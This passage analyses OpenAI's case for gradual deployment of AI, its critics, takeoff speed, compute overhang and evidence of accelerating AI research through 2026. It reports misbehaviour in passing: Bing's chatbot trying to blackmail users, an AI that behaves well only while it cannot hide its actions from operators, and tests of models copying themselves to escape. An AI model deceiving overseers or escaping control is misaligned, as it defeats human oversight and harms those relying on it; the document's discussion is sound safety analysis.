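The most useful product of these years was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what people asked. The original model had learned only to continue text, so a customer who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions. OpenAI took prompts that customers had submitted through the interface, paid people to write and rank answers to them, and used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce the sort of answer those people preferred. OpenAI later used much the same method to train ChatGPT.

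OpenAI says that InstructGPT began as research on long-term alignment, without a commercial purpose, but deployment helped OpenAI train and test it. Customers supplied realistic requests to train on, and OpenAI used tests it had developed while running the interface to check that the new models had not become less safe. Developers then overwhelmingly chose InstructGPT over the original. A model that stayed on task and wrote fewer false or offensive things was a better product, so in this case making the system safer also pleased customers.

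The company did not expect that to last. It warned in the same 2022 post that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, and that a developer who waited would have to give up immediate profits. It also said that a tool can help its user and still harm everyone else, such as when automated copywriting saves a writer time but fills the web with junk.

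## The argument of February 2023, step by step

OpenAI had practised gradual release for four years before it set out the full case that the practice would make AGI safer. Sam Altman made that case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), which the company published on 24 February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. He thanked ten people for reviewing drafts, including Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thought OpenAI was on course to get everyone killed. Soares later published *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, which prints many of Altman's draft sentences beside the final ones and shows where the argument changed.

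Altman spread the steps of his argument through the essay and left some of them out. In order, and with a few of OpenAI's own words for each, they are:

1. Society can't give up on AGI for good and shouldn't want to. Altman did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".
2. Nobody can plan the arrival of AGI in advance, since "most expert predictions have been wrong so far".
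3. Real use teaches developers what research can't, because what seems right in theory "often plays out more strangely than expected in practice".
4. Mistakes cost less early on, so people should work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".
5. People, policymakers and institutions need "time to understand what's happening" before they can adapt the economy and pass regulation.
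6. Developers often can't finish the safety work first and build strong systems afterwards: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models."
7. Developers should therefore release successively stronger systems and learn from each, in order to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios".

The argument starts from the premise that AGI is coming and a developer has to prepare for it. If forecasts are unreliable, the developer needs experience, which comes from use. It should gather that experience while mistakes do little harm, and everyone else can prepare during the same period. It can't put off building strong systems until the safety research is complete, because researchers need strong systems to work on. It should therefore build them and release them one after another.

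In the draft, Altman wrote that OpenAI released weaker systems to "avoid" a one-shot scenario, in which the first attempt has to succeed because failure would leave no chance of a second. Soares objected that releasing weak systems would not help with the one-shot problems he expected. In the published essay, "avoid" became "minimize", a weaker claim that is easier to defend. But a developer could follow the argument, avoid many such scenarios and still eventually face one.

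### What the footnotes add

Altman's evidence that expert predictions fail is a footnote with two examples, both of them OpenAI's own mistakes. The company had not expected making models bigger to matter as much as it did. When it realised this, it also saw that it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit, so it changed its structure. It had also believed it should release everything it made, but later decided it should instead work out how to share access and benefits safely.

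These are honest examples, but they concern fundraising and publishing rather than forecasts of how a dangerous system would behave. Altman supplied the missing step in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Fridman asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argues that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. Altman said there was some chance of that, but he thought that much of the formative work on AI safety dated from before people believed in large language models, and that its proponents had not updated it enough. He said the only way he knew to solve such a problem was "iterating our way through it".

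If experts' predictions about a new field are usually wrong, their hopeful prediction that experience with chatbots will help with a superintelligence may be wrong too. Altman could reply that each new release tests this prediction, and that a developer will notice when old lessons stop working. That reply is fair as long as someone does notice, and the failure that reveals the problem is not itself catastrophic.

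The essay's other footnote lists what Altman called "gifts", ways AI had turned out better than OpenAI once expected. Building AGI would apparently take huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was attempting it. Intelligence seemed less likely to emerge from programs competing and evolving in ways people couldn't observe. And language models had made unexpected progress in learning from human writing and preferences.

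Altman discussed timing in the same footnote. AGI might arrive soon or late, and the takeoff after it might be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. They expected that if AGI came soon, developers would coordinate more easily and there would be a smaller compute overhang, the stock of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump. Altman needed the footnote to justify building the systems soon, because the numbered steps alone would suit a developer that built them very slowly.

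Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had organised itself to have the greatest effect in a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff, and that he was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs". His examples of slow takeoffs were not very slow. He contrasted a one-year takeoff with one of ten years, or even five. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside account of the case for this combination, adds a practical reason to take it seriously. It argues that the world is likely to take this path, whether or not it is the safest, because a leading laboratory believes in it.

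### Why users, and why early

Even if theory is a poor guide, a company could learn from its own tests without releasing anything. The February essay does not answer this objection, but OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, does: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company said it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its systems, which matches what it had found with GPT-3's customers.

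The April post also contains a good example of this method. ChatGPT's users flagged wrong answers, and OpenAI used this feedback as a main source of data for improving factual accuracy. GPT-4, the next model, was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. Users could often see these mistakes, report them easily, and help OpenAI correct a later model. But OpenAI also spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and training it to behave better before releasing it. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to answer requests for forbidden content, but did not say how much of that improvement came from user feedback and how much from its own work before release.

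Altman hardly argued for the claim that early mistakes do little harm. He came closer in May 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said that people have a great deal of control over it and that it does tasks rather than whole jobs. A person who reads each answer before acting on it can catch many of the mistakes, but this reason for expecting little harm weakens when a system acts without human review.

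People outside OpenAI can also change what a released system can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, described how OpenAI's plug-ins for ChatGPT had quickly led outsiders to build AutoGPT, which gave a model access to the internet and let it write code with less human involvement. Whether a model is a tool in Altman's sense therefore depends partly on what its users attach to it.

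At the hearing, Altman said roughly where the low stakes would end. He thought existing models did not need a licence but later ones would. Asked for thresholds, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create new biological agents. He also gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". These criteria are much more useful than a general reference to low stakes because people can test for them.

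The Senate hearing also bears on the claim that society needs time. Needing time doesn't mean society will use it well, but Altman was optimistic because he thought people adapt quickly. He said that when Photoshop came out, doctored images fooled people for a while, and then people learned to suspect them. AI would be like that "on steroids", and this time public education would have to work alongside regulation and responsible companies. Photoshop is a better precedent for the education than for the regulation, because individuals learned to distrust photographs without waiting for an agency to hire staff or a committee to agree on a text.

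The senators were less confident in their own ability to respond. Dick Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. A week earlier the committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue he said had gone almost two decades without attention, which is longer than either of Altman's slow takeoffs. Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and should create an agency to do it. Richard Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that the companies would outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

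Josh Hawley gave OpenAI strong evidence for its case when he said that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. The release of ChatGPT had drawn legislators' attention to AI in a way that years of published research had not, though they had not yet done anything to prepare.

### Safety and capability together

Altman called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately. OpenAI's reason, given in its April post, was that stronger models are easier to steer because they follow instructions better. Altman told Fridman that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, made models more useful as well as better aligned, and that the line between safety and capability work was much fuzzier than outsiders thought.

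This explains why a safety researcher would want access to a strong model, but it doesn't show that safety research will keep up as models improve. Soares agreed that progress in safety and capability was often connected, but thought capability was usually far ahead. If capability had stopped advancing in early 2023, he argued, researchers would still have had many years of alignment work to do on the existing models, such as studying how they worked internally. The draft he read didn't address this. In the published version, Altman added that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" must increase.

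That addition corrects the premise, because the ratio between safety and capability stays the same if they merely advance in step. Soares thought that keeping that ratio, or even improving it slightly, would be fatal. Altman did not explain in the essay how to measure the ratio. In March he told Fridman that he cared about alignment improving faster than capability and that GPT-4 was the best-aligned model OpenAI had released. He also admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a method for aligning a very powerful system. The February essay included a plan to use AI to help find such a method.

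### The essay's own hedges

Altman qualified the argument more than people usually do when they repeat it. He wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious about creating and releasing models as its systems approached AGI, and that it would need to be more cautious than many users would like. He acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, but said OpenAI would act as if they were existential.

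He also wanted outside checks on the company's judgement. He said developers such as OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. At some point they might also need outside review before training them, and the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how quickly they increased the computing power used for new models. He called for public standards on when to stop a training run, when to release a model and when to withdraw it. He thought major governments should know about training runs above a certain size. In April OpenAI added that a later model might need longer than GPT-4's six months, and that policymakers and developers would have to make sure no one cut corners to get ahead.

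A company following this argument might release systems rarely, or stop releasing them for long periods. But Altman said most of these measures would start at some future point, which he did not define. Soares found the clause on changing course too vague to understand and asked him to clarify it. Altman added three words, specifying that OpenAI would change its plans "around continuous deployment".

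Altman also counted OpenAI's nonprofit control and capped returns as safeguards. On 28 October 2025, however, OpenAI added a notice above the essay that the essay's information about the company's structure was outdated, as the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* shows.

Altman expected a fast final stage, in which the intervals between systems would shrink just as the systems became most dangerous. Of his hedges, this one fits worst with the rest of the argument. Releasing more systems would not be enough during that period, and he relied on developers to coordinate and slow down at critical junctures. Soares doubted that there was much of a plan behind this. He had heard little more than continuous deployment and a hope of learning something, which he did not expect to slow a runaway process.

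Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. At the same time, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Six assumptions

Altman's conclusion depends on six premises that he mostly took for granted. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, so each needs to be named and tested separately.

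- PACE: change is slow enough to respond to. A developer has time to study one system and correct its faults before a much more dangerous one exists, and so does everyone else who has to prepare.
- VISIBILITY: failures show themselves. A user can see that an answer is nonsense, but may never learn that a model has misled them skilfully.
- RECOVERY: people can undo the failures, or at least survive them and repair the damage.
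- TRANSFER: lessons hold for the next system. OpenAI made this assumption explicit in March 2025, when it wrote that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.
- UPTAKE: institutions use the time that a gradual transition gives them.
- EXPOSURE: the public meets systems close to the strongest in existence. If the strongest ones stay inside the laboratories, people prepare for the wrong thing.

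| Step in the argument | What it assumes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable | None of the six | It rules out a permanent halt and leaves every slower route open |
| Expert predictions mostly fail | None of the six | It rests on past errors, though it is also a reason to doubt predictions of TRANSFER |
| Real use teaches what research can't | VISIBILITY, TRANSFER, EXPOSURE | Developers can't learn from failures they never see, and users can't reveal the faults of a model they have never tried |
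| Early stakes are low | RECOVERY | An early mistake is cheap only if people can put it right |
| People and institutions need time | PACE, UPTAKE, EXPOSURE | They need enough time, a reason to act, and an accurate idea of what is coming |
| Safety and capability advance together | PACE, TRANSFER | Researchers must finish the safety work before the next system arrives, and it must still apply to that system |
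| Release successive systems | All six | Developers and society both have to learn enough before a failure becomes irreversible |

Part of the argument can survive some of these failures. If legislators waste the time, the developer may still learn how to build a safer model. If the developer's lessons stop applying to new systems, hospitals and banks may still benefit from some warning. But if RECOVERY fails, neither the developer nor the public benefits, because they cannot use a lesson from a disaster that nobody can repair.

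The assumptions can also conflict. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023. So when ChatGPT introduced the public to GPT-3.5 in November 2022, the company already had a considerably stronger model. It was using the delay to make GPT-4 safer, as most critics would want. But the longer a developer tests each system in private, the further the public's idea of AI falls behind, which weakens EXPOSURE. A developer could avoid this by publishing what an unreleased model can do, though Altman thought people learn more from experiencing a system themselves than from reading about it.

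Soares mainly objected to the argument about pace. He expected sharp changes that had almost nothing to do with OpenAI's release schedule, so a series of chatbots would not smooth them out. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay was more sympathetic to Altman. If the danger is that people won't be able to iterate in the usual way, the commenter wrote, it is not crazy to conclude that they had better find a way to iterate, since the alternative is to work out everything from first principles. That is a good reason to look for a way to iterate, but it does not show that public releases are the right kind of iteration for the failure Soares feared.

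### Scott Alexander's critique

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had written *Should AI Be Open?* in 2015, thought the essay was excellent and distrusted it for that reason. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) asked readers to imagine a statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. The company has consulted the leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but it will keep selling oil until then. He thought OpenAI was making the same sort of promise, to behave responsibly at a later time of its choosing.

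He saw an obvious objection to the comparison. Every extra bit of warming does harm, but a chatbot may do none, so a company might reasonably build chatbots now and start worrying later. He answered that chatbots "burn timeline," meaning they bring forward the date at which AI becomes dangerous. A year earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had put superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, its forecast was 2031. He suspected the change was an overreaction, but taken at face value, it left alignment researchers eight years to solve their problem instead of twenty.

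His sharpest point was that a gradual approach, meant to let society adjust to each system, would mean releasing one, waiting until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. He thought OpenAI was gradualist only in that it did not do all its research in secret and release the results at once, and that there were many better plans than either doing that or moving at full speed.

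Alexander then tried to reconstruct the reasons OpenAI might have for its speed. One was that a responsible company two years ahead of less responsible developers can use that lead only once. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to study how to stop language models from saying rude things, while slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years to study the systems that matter. By this reasoning, the company should move quickly now and save its lead until then. He also gave a version of the compute overhang argument.

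In his last reconstruction, he supposed that an AI would sooner or later do something frightening enough to produce a serious international response, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before a misaligned superintelligence than five months before. But his own example shows that even a highly visible warning achieves very little if people don't act on it. When Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail its users, people laughed because nobody came to harm, and no serious international response followed.

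He doubted all three arguments. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had then produced comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so he saw no lead to save. The alignment researchers he had talked to said they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. The plan also depended on companies giving up profitable products at the critical moment and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis. If either failed to do so, the world would have lost the time without any benefit.

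Alexander still welcomed the essay and wanted to hold OpenAI to it, starting with clearer conditions for when its commitments would take effect. For example, the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival might apply once that rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. He asked who would judge the odds, decide which projects were safety-conscious, and define AGI. As a model, he described an oil company that legally bound itself to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming.

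The best reply to him is that a developer who followed his waiting rule to the letter would never release a second system, because people have not fully adapted even to the car and researchers never learn everything about anything. Meanwhile, its competitors would carry on. If, as he pointed out, several companies could match OpenAI within months, OpenAI could not have protected the twenty years by waiting alone.

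Eight years could also be more useful than twenty if researchers had capable models to experiment on and senators were asking for advice. In many of the twenty years, a few researchers might have studied weak systems while no legislature took an interest. Alexander partly accepted this. One researcher had told him that the arguments for acceleration made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. But the same researcher no longer believed them, which suggests that by 2023 time was scarcer than models for safety researchers.

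The reply defeats the strict waiting rule, but Alexander's criticism doesn't rely on that rule. He could ask only that the interval between releases depend on how much people have learned and prepared in the meantime, and Altman's seven steps don't specify any interval. OpenAI was willing to wait, since it held GPT-4 back for more than six months, but it based the length of the delay on what it wanted to find out about its own model. A school that was still deciding what to do about ChatGPT had to start thinking about GPT-4 in March.

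## Whether building AGI sooner makes the transition slower

Scott Alexander's charge that chatbots "burn timeline" would be decisive if only the arrival date of dangerous AI mattered, but the speed of the takeoff matters too. Altman suggests in a footnote that building AGI sooner may make the takeoff slower, because the compute overhang, or unused computing power, will be smaller. PACE, the assumption that change is slow enough to respond to, depends heavily on whether he was right. If he was, a developer can hurry now and still leave people time during the takeoff, when they most need it. If he was wrong, hurrying shortens the time before the takeoff without slowing the takeoff itself.

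### Four combinations

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Little time to prepare beforehand, then years to study very capable systems. Altman's "safest quadrant" | Little time before AGI and little after it |
| **AGI late** | Decades to prepare, then years to study very capable systems | Decades to prepare with weak systems, then a sudden change |

Altman wrote only that short timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff, not that an early AGI is safer in itself. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be preferable, since it allows the same time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument for building AGI sooner is that this combination may not be available, because chips accumulate and new developers enter the field while everyone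 waits.

The argument also works only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. That is plausible for safety research, because researchers could experiment on very strong systems, and for regulation, because governments usually act after they have seen a problem. One commenter on the essay guessed that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. Another thought a month during takeoff was ten times as valuable to alignment researchers as a month beforehand. If both guesses are right, the pause loses more than it gains, but it would be worthwhile if the later months were worth less than twice as much as the earlier ones.

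A third commenter objected that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. It can choose only whether to hurry, without knowing which kind of world it is in. A reply estimated the odds by assuming two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they hurry. In the other, spare computing power matters a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. But this result depends entirely on the guess that hurrying improves the chance tenfold in the second world, which is the point in dispute. If hurrying instead lowered the chance there from 5% to 4%, holding back would give the higher average.

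### How slow is slow?

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI who later reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth would average about 19% a year for four years, compared with roughly 3% in ordinary times, before the first year in which output doubled.

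Christiano expected that to happen because it is usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and a worse AGI would still have nearly as much effect. He thought technology had mostly developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knew of was that a modest biological change had made humans enormously more powerful than chimpanzees. He didn't find it convincing, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at science, whereas engineers will try to make every early AI useful.

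Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's argument in 2021. He accepted that a slightly weaker system always comes first, but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, he argued, its uranium pile was almost self-sustaining, but this gave the public no useful warning. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. He also thought weaker AI would have trouble getting past regulators and into the economy, so economic growth might stay at around 5% a year until a misaligned system killed everyone.

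His most damaging example for OpenAI is about concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. A small, gradual improvement in ability may therefore change its behaviour completely. A developer who had watched the weaker system for a year would have seen only good conduct.

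Christiano's test can also give a misleading answer even when AI improves steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may be too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.05% of world output and its output grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Starting from 100, total output in the next four years is 103, 111, 159 and 612. AI's output grew at the same rate throughout, but total output almost quadrupled in the last year without having doubled in the four years before it.

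An engineer who worked with these systems would have had several years' notice, while a finance minister who watched the growth figures would have had about a year. This is a reason to want public releases, which let people see the technology before it affects the economy. But it also means that a takeoff gradual enough for OpenAI's researchers may be very sudden for the institutions that were supposed to adapt.

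### What a pause leaves behind

To illustrate the overhang argument, suppose the computing power used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year. Governments then forbid larger runs for two years, but factories keep making chips at the usual pace. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model with 4 × 4 = 16 times the computing power of the previous largest run, without having built any models of intermediate size.

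Better algorithms also make the jump larger, because they let a developer get the same result from fewer calculations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, accounts for this with a measure called "effective compute", the quantity of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year during the ban, they multiply the jump by another factor of 36.

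| What stops for two years | From more chips | From better algorithms | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs only | 16 | 36 | 576 |
| Larger runs and chip building | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Larger runs and algorithm research | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | None |

Altman's argument therefore counts against a ban on large runs alone. If chip building stops too, the hardware part of the jump disappears and the reason he gave no longer applies. Chip building may even be easier to stop. As one commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* pointed out, it depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow down everyone. Algorithms are harder to police because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere.

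Effective compute would also have grown 576-fold over the same two years without the ban, so the ban removes the intermediate systems without making the eventual one any stronger. People get two years free of new dangers but lose the chance to learn from the intermediate models. The jump after the ban would probably be smaller than 576-fold, since chipmakers would sell fewer chips to customers who couldn't use them for training, and researchers would find fewer new algorithms without large experiments.

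A developer also doesn't have to use the whole stock at once. It could resume with a model that has 24 times the effective compute of the last one, which is a normal year's growth in this example, and study it for a year before taking the second step. An overhang leads to a jump only if developers are competing or impatient. The risk therefore depends on whether developers who managed to agree on a pause could also agree on how to end it. If they could, the overhang is a weak objection to pausing.

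In the main text of Altman's essay, OpenAI suggested limiting the computing power used for new models. Unless developers also limited chips, this would create the overhang Altman warned about in the footnote.

An early AGI could also leave a lot of computing power unused. If somebody had built AGI in 2023 with the methods of the time, developers could still have spent far more on chips than they were spending, so the possible jump afterwards would have been very large. Waiting lets more chips accumulate, but it may also let developers reach the limit of what they can afford. The footnote makes most sense if AGI requires nearly all the computing power that anyone can assemble, because the next big improvement then has to wait for more factories and power stations.

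Alexander gave a version of the argument that depends on algorithms instead. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagined an AI with an IQ of 200 that we could still handle and a later one with an IQ of 1,000 that we couldn't. If researchers find all the easy algorithmic improvements now, the first AI can't find them later and use them to improve quickly. It will need bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Hurrying would have this benefit only if the easy improvements run out before the first AI arrives.

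### Seven trillion dollars, and Stargate

In February 2024, a year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that this plan conflicted with the footnote, because if unused chips make takeoff faster, making so many more of them could bring about the fast takeoff Altman feared. The article said he was unlikely to get the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chipmaking equipment. It asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

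Daniel (2024) reports in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman publicly answered critics of the chip plan by saying people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why we would fail. His answer defends effort but doesn't address the overhang. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The sum was a small fraction of $7 trillion but still enormous, and the overhang objection applied to it too.

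OpenAI has better replies than the one Altman gave. An overhang consists of *unused* computing power, and a company that trains on new chips as soon as they arrive leaves none. Its models get stronger in steps as data centres open, and researchers can look for problems at each step before the hardware for the next one exists. Heavy spending now also rules out a sudden spending spree later, because the world already spends hundreds of billions and can't multiply that a hundredfold in a year or two. Governments and investors might have increased AI companies' budgets that much if the companies had stayed small until somebody proved that AGI was within reach.

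According to Pachocki (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI concluded around 2017 that progress came mainly from increasing computing power. It sought much more than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI turned out. Every competitor could give the same reason, and if they all act on it, the total stock of chips grows faster than any of them would need if it had no competitors.

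The replies are a better answer to the charge of inconsistency than to the danger. The owner of a data centre that serves ChatGPT's customers could switch much of it to training or to running AI researchers if that became more valuable. Commercial success therefore creates a reserve of computing power that can have much the same effect as an overhang, even though the chips aren't idle. Chips in constant use may also cause a fast takeoff without any sudden jump, and steady growth at a very high rate doesn't provide the extra time Altman wanted in 2023.

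Early release can also speed up AI development, because a product that shows investors and rivals what is possible attracts money and competition, as ChatGPT did. A defender can fairly answer that if OpenAI had held back, someone else would have released a similar system later, and the public would have faced a bigger jump. But even if early release made the steps smaller, it may also have made them come faster.

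### The pace up to December 2026

For several years, the evidence was consistent with OpenAI's case. Models improved quickly, but no single one made the previous systems irrelevant overnight. Even the forecasters who expected the most dramatic change had to push back their timelines. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's figures in February 2026 and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

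Altman was already less relaxed that same month, when he told an audience in New Delhi that progress inside the leading companies was faster than he had anticipated and that the world was not prepared, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July he thought the singularity, the point at which technological change escapes human control, had already arrived. An expert quoted in the article replied that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't prove that it had.

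Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It measured how well 13 of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning, predicted unseen text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with a long, even transition. But it doesn't mean that AI became seven times as capable or dangerous, because a given fall in error doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in practical ability, and one company's code is a narrow test.

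METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, studied how much research had sped up at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and why. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its research for the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

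In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

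They checked this with several simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a date in the second half of 2027, and extending staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems, and the staff reports may be too optimistic. Still, even the slowest of these extrapolations leaves less than two years. If output exploded in 2028, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because a four-year doubling finished by then would have required growth of about 19% a year since 2024, and actual growth has been far lower.

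Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to give them more chips. In his model, the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once he allows for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

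This makes the forecast a little less alarming, because making more chips is harder than copying a program. But it strengthens the objection to Stargate because, according to Tadepalli, more chips speed up research directly, even if a company uses them all as soon as they arrive. He favours regulations that limit the computing power available for research.

Evidence about algorithms counts even more against the 2023 argument. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms had become about six times more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the method puts models' abilities on a common scale, compares them with the computing power used in training, and statistically separates the gains due to more chips from those due to better software. If the computing power used in training runs also grows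 fourfold a year, software adds about 2.6 doublings of effective compute a year and hardware adds 2. OpenAI's November 2025 estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling 40-fold a year isn't directly comparable, because it doesn't measure the computation needed to train a model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more weight, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how many it used. If they overestimated most for the newest models, the sixfold estimate is too low.

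Pachocki sees the same history differently, describing new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", which researchers tend to make when they have plenty of computing power. The two accounts are compatible, since Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use chips to run experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and those algorithms get more out of every chip, including those bought years ago.

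So a developer can't keep takeoff slow just by leaving no hardware idle. Alexander's version of the argument also fails, because years of intense research have not exhausted the easy improvements. Since 2023, timelines have turned out short, as OpenAI preferred, but the slow takeoff that was supposed to come with them now looks doubtful. That doesn't prove that hurrying caused the acceleration, or that an AGI built in 2040 would have had a slower takeoff. But nobody can count on PACE from now on without a deliberate effort to slow down.

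The coordination half of Altman's footnote has held up better. Obsolete called it "far from obvious" in 2024 that short timelines would help developers coordinate. But Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they could monitor their models well enough. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent figures and said he was eager to collaborate. Companies rarely share such data. An exchange like this is easier to start among a few developers than among fifty, although developers give up much less by sharing a graph than by delaying a model.

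Unlike a cap on the size of training runs, a limit of the kind Pachocki proposed covers better algorithms as well as more chips. But it doesn't cover improvements from reinforcement learning, and chips and ideas would keep accumulating while it was in force. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano, who gave slow takeoff its standard definition, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. He has gone further than Pachocki's proposal and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

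## What the release of ChatGPT did to competition and incentives

OpenAI's staff expected the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to be a minor event. They called it a "low-key research preview", and the company told them not to present it as a product launch, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the release. Others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Willison (2023).

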